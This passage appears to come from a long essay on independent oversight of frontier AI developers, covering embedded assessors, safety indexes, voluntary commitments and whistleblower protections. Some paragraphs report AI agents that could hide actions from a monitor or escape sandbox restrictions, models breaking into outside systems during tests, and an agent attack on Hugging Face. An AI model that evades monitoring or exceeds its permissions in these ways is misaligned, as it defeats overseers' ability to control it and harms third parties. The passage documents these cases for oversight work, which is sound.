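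Practical tests have had clearer effects. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions, and a way for coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, though the researchers hadn't checked the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. It isn't public whether the Safety and Security Committee received the full report.

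A company can also find problems while it prepares for an assessor. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

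The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face attack was more limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, later extended to six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as far less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms came from the investigators.

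### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on leading developers to accept embedded assessors, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says METR can publicly describe what Anthropic removes and say whether it agrees. Anthropic compared the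 arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank regulator can also order changes and METR can only publish.

METR's next two reports on Anthropic came from older agreements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal August report, which argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based this on several claims:

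- The models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.
- Severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reassurance may soon disappear, because the next model will be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

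The second report drew on far more evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people often judge their own productivity poorly.

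METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's safety framework in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

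In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi read Anthropic's 2026 framework as creating points at which executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto big advances in capability. If management alone judges whether a model has crossed the threshold for such a veto, the directors and trustees may never get to vote. METR's second opinion on that judgement is useful, but nobody has said publicly whether the board or the trust discussed it.

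METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. The concern about helping other developers go faster is a reasonable safety argument, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

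In three reports from October and November, METR could publish less of its evidence when it had seen more.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | The internal report | Veto or redact | The full review, after minor edits |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring, with Redwood | Code, documents and some staff for three weeks | Redact, without METR being free to say so | A broad summary |
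| Study of AI research at Anthropic | Sensitive data and interviews over 11 weeks | Redact, but METR could say so | The main conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

A company can share its secrets with its own board, so assessors could send their full reports to the board's safety committee, as nuclear inspectors can send theirs to a power company's directors. Anthropic's trustees could also use their right to information to request the full reports. Neither company appears to have published a rule that its directors must receive assessors' full reports.

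### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. Three of them examine whether models behave as their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they didn't. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives many of the agreements' terms.

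| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Not stated | Covers only one run, and a second study awaits agreement |
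| Transluce | The quality of tests that OpenAI runs on trained models | Six weeks, with another eight planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rules for publishing information from interviews are stricter. For example, if an employee told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor, Apollo could publish this only if it confirmed the fact independently or OpenAI formally vouched for it. If OpenAI refused to vouch for it, Apollo could say so.

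Employees who aren't on the approved list can contact the assessors, but they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff with bad news therefore can't easily raise it in private. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees message one another. The OpenAI staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May, before the Hugging Face attack, might have discussed it there. OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list.

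These terms fall well short of the access Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching assessors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate at all. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi added that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though he welcomed the programme as a first step. Directors particularly need that check, because they can't easily see for themselves whether staff follow the rules.

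In mid-November California also sued OpenAI. Attorney general Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations until a court rules, but the lawsuit could reveal what OpenAI's managers and the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack. None of the assessors' published terms covers that question.

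### Who pays the assessors?

In a September post, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depends on money tied to Anthropic. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and Bass argued that their charitable network, which includes Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, supports METR. Forbes estimated that the shares could be up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. The post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated its claims without checking them.

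METR says that it is funded by donations, has never taken money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of leading developers. Its website doesn't list Moskovitz's organisations among its named donors, though the list isn't complete. METR does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. Its reviews are also evidence against the idea that the money buys favourable treatment. In the month before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR criticised the company's risk report and said that Anthropic might have crossed one of its own thresholds.

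The assessors rely more directly on developers for access. METR can't study a company that won't give it access, so its staff have some reason to avoid a fight that might end the relationship, whoever their donors are. OpenAI chose its four assessors and agreed different terms with each. Goodfire has another possible conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI would be poorly placed to criticise it, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

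Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, notes that Paul Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei. Christiano founded the organisation from which METR grew, and now sits on the OpenAI committee that should be reading METR's findings about OpenAI. These ties don't show that METR has softened a report, but a board that relied on a single assessor would have no way to notice a softened report, so using several is sensible.

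Developers also worry that assessors could take secrets to a rival or lose them to thieves. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Better security would weaken one of the developers' best arguments for limiting assessors' access.

### Grades for nine developers

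The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) for summer 2026 covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas. Four of the indicators are on governance and accountability. Staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded every company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, and a C is about 2.

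| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Governance | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
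| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated | F | F |

The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be. If one of the seven reviewers marked a company a full grade higher throughout, its average would rise by about 0.14. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is meaningless on that scale, while it would take about two such reviewers to erase OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

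Among the reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger have long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers with other views might have graded the whole industry more generously, though they would probably still have put Anthropic above Mistral. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the reviewers may have missed good practices there.

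The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance without having seen the October filing that described the founders' special share, and gave OpenAI a C without knowing about the Hugging Face attack.

The reviewers' written advice is often more useful to directors than the grades. They recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal review committee. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

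The index has probably made companies disclose more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the next edition. But the index covers most of the leading developers, so there is no comparison group to show what they would have done without it. The most important promises also got weaker during the period it covers.

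SaferAI, a French nonprofit, uses stricter criteria, taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied 65 such criteria to twelve developers and found overall scores between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. These ratings don't measure whether a company follows its framework, and a cautious company with a short document would score badly.

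### Promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024 sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and protecting their models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked public records for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The study measured disclosure, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero.

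At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep within the limits they had set. Twelve developers had published frameworks by late 2025, some of them after the deadline. This is a partial success, since few companies had such a document before, but publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to keep.

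The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. According to TIME, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. Google disagreed, and nobody had the power to settle the question.

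*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record, written in reply to a list of the company's failings by Nathan Calvin of Encode. Amodei said the framework had to become more flexible, and pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but gave them only to selected partners until June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. He thought this delay had used up a large part of a lead of several months. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product without outside punishment, but not of a check on management, since Amodei favoured the delay.

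### Experts and the pull of profit

Specialists largely agreed years ago on what developers should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey led by Jonas Schuett, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society groups about 50 practices, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and let third parties audit their models. Respondents from AI companies were, on average, the most supportive. The researchers chose whom to invite, most safety frameworks did not yet exist, and the survey can't show which practices work. But it suggests that disagreement among experts about the value of audits was not why developers failed to let auditors in.

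*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) offers an explanation. "Amoral drift" is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way markets can push a company towards profit even when many of its owners care about other things. The article applies the term to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both adopted unusual structures to resist investors but still needed billions of dollars and a few hundred sought-after researchers. Investors and researchers can push a company towards profit without controlling its board.

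The weakened pause pledges fit this account well, but they also fit a more favourable one, in which managers sincerely concluded that stopping alone would only help a less careful rival. If every leading developer agreed to slow down together, managers who had only feared their rivals should accept strict limits, while companies that had drifted towards profit would look for reasons to refuse.

### What employees can say

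Employees usually know about a problem before anyone else, but for years OpenAI discouraged them from talking about it after they left. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares. Within days, press coverage and anger among staff led OpenAI to drop the terms and release former employees from them, without action by a court or regulator.

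The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred large developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to deal with it. Each large developer must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share them with its officers and directors at least every three months. Officers and directors accused in a report don't receive it. This is the only measure in this section that legally requires bad news to reach the board. But a warning can turn into an incident in less than three months. OpenAI's staff had their first warning in May, and its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

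The law doesn't clearly protect someone who talks to an outside assessor. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The details aren't public, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But other employees could easily conclude that being frank with METR or Apollo is dangerous, and OpenAI's list of approved interviewees gives them another reason to be careful.

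Staff have also acted together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. The letter may have made this easier for them, but the Hugging Face attack came in the same month, and the effects can't be separated. The signatories addressed the government, not their own directors, possibly because they wanted rules that would bind every company, which no single board can provide.

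Others have resigned, including David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports on twelve major releases. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes at length an essay in which Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted developers to hire such people and to adopt the layers of backup and slow, careful planning used at nuclear plants. He also argued that the industry should look beyond specific rules and new laws to its culture.

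Robinson's account carries particular weight because he wrote many of the documents that OpenAI's directors would have relied on, and he worried mainly about ordinary accidents, not human extinction. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". A resignation can alert the public and sometimes a regulator, but the company also loses someone who could have explained the problem to the board.
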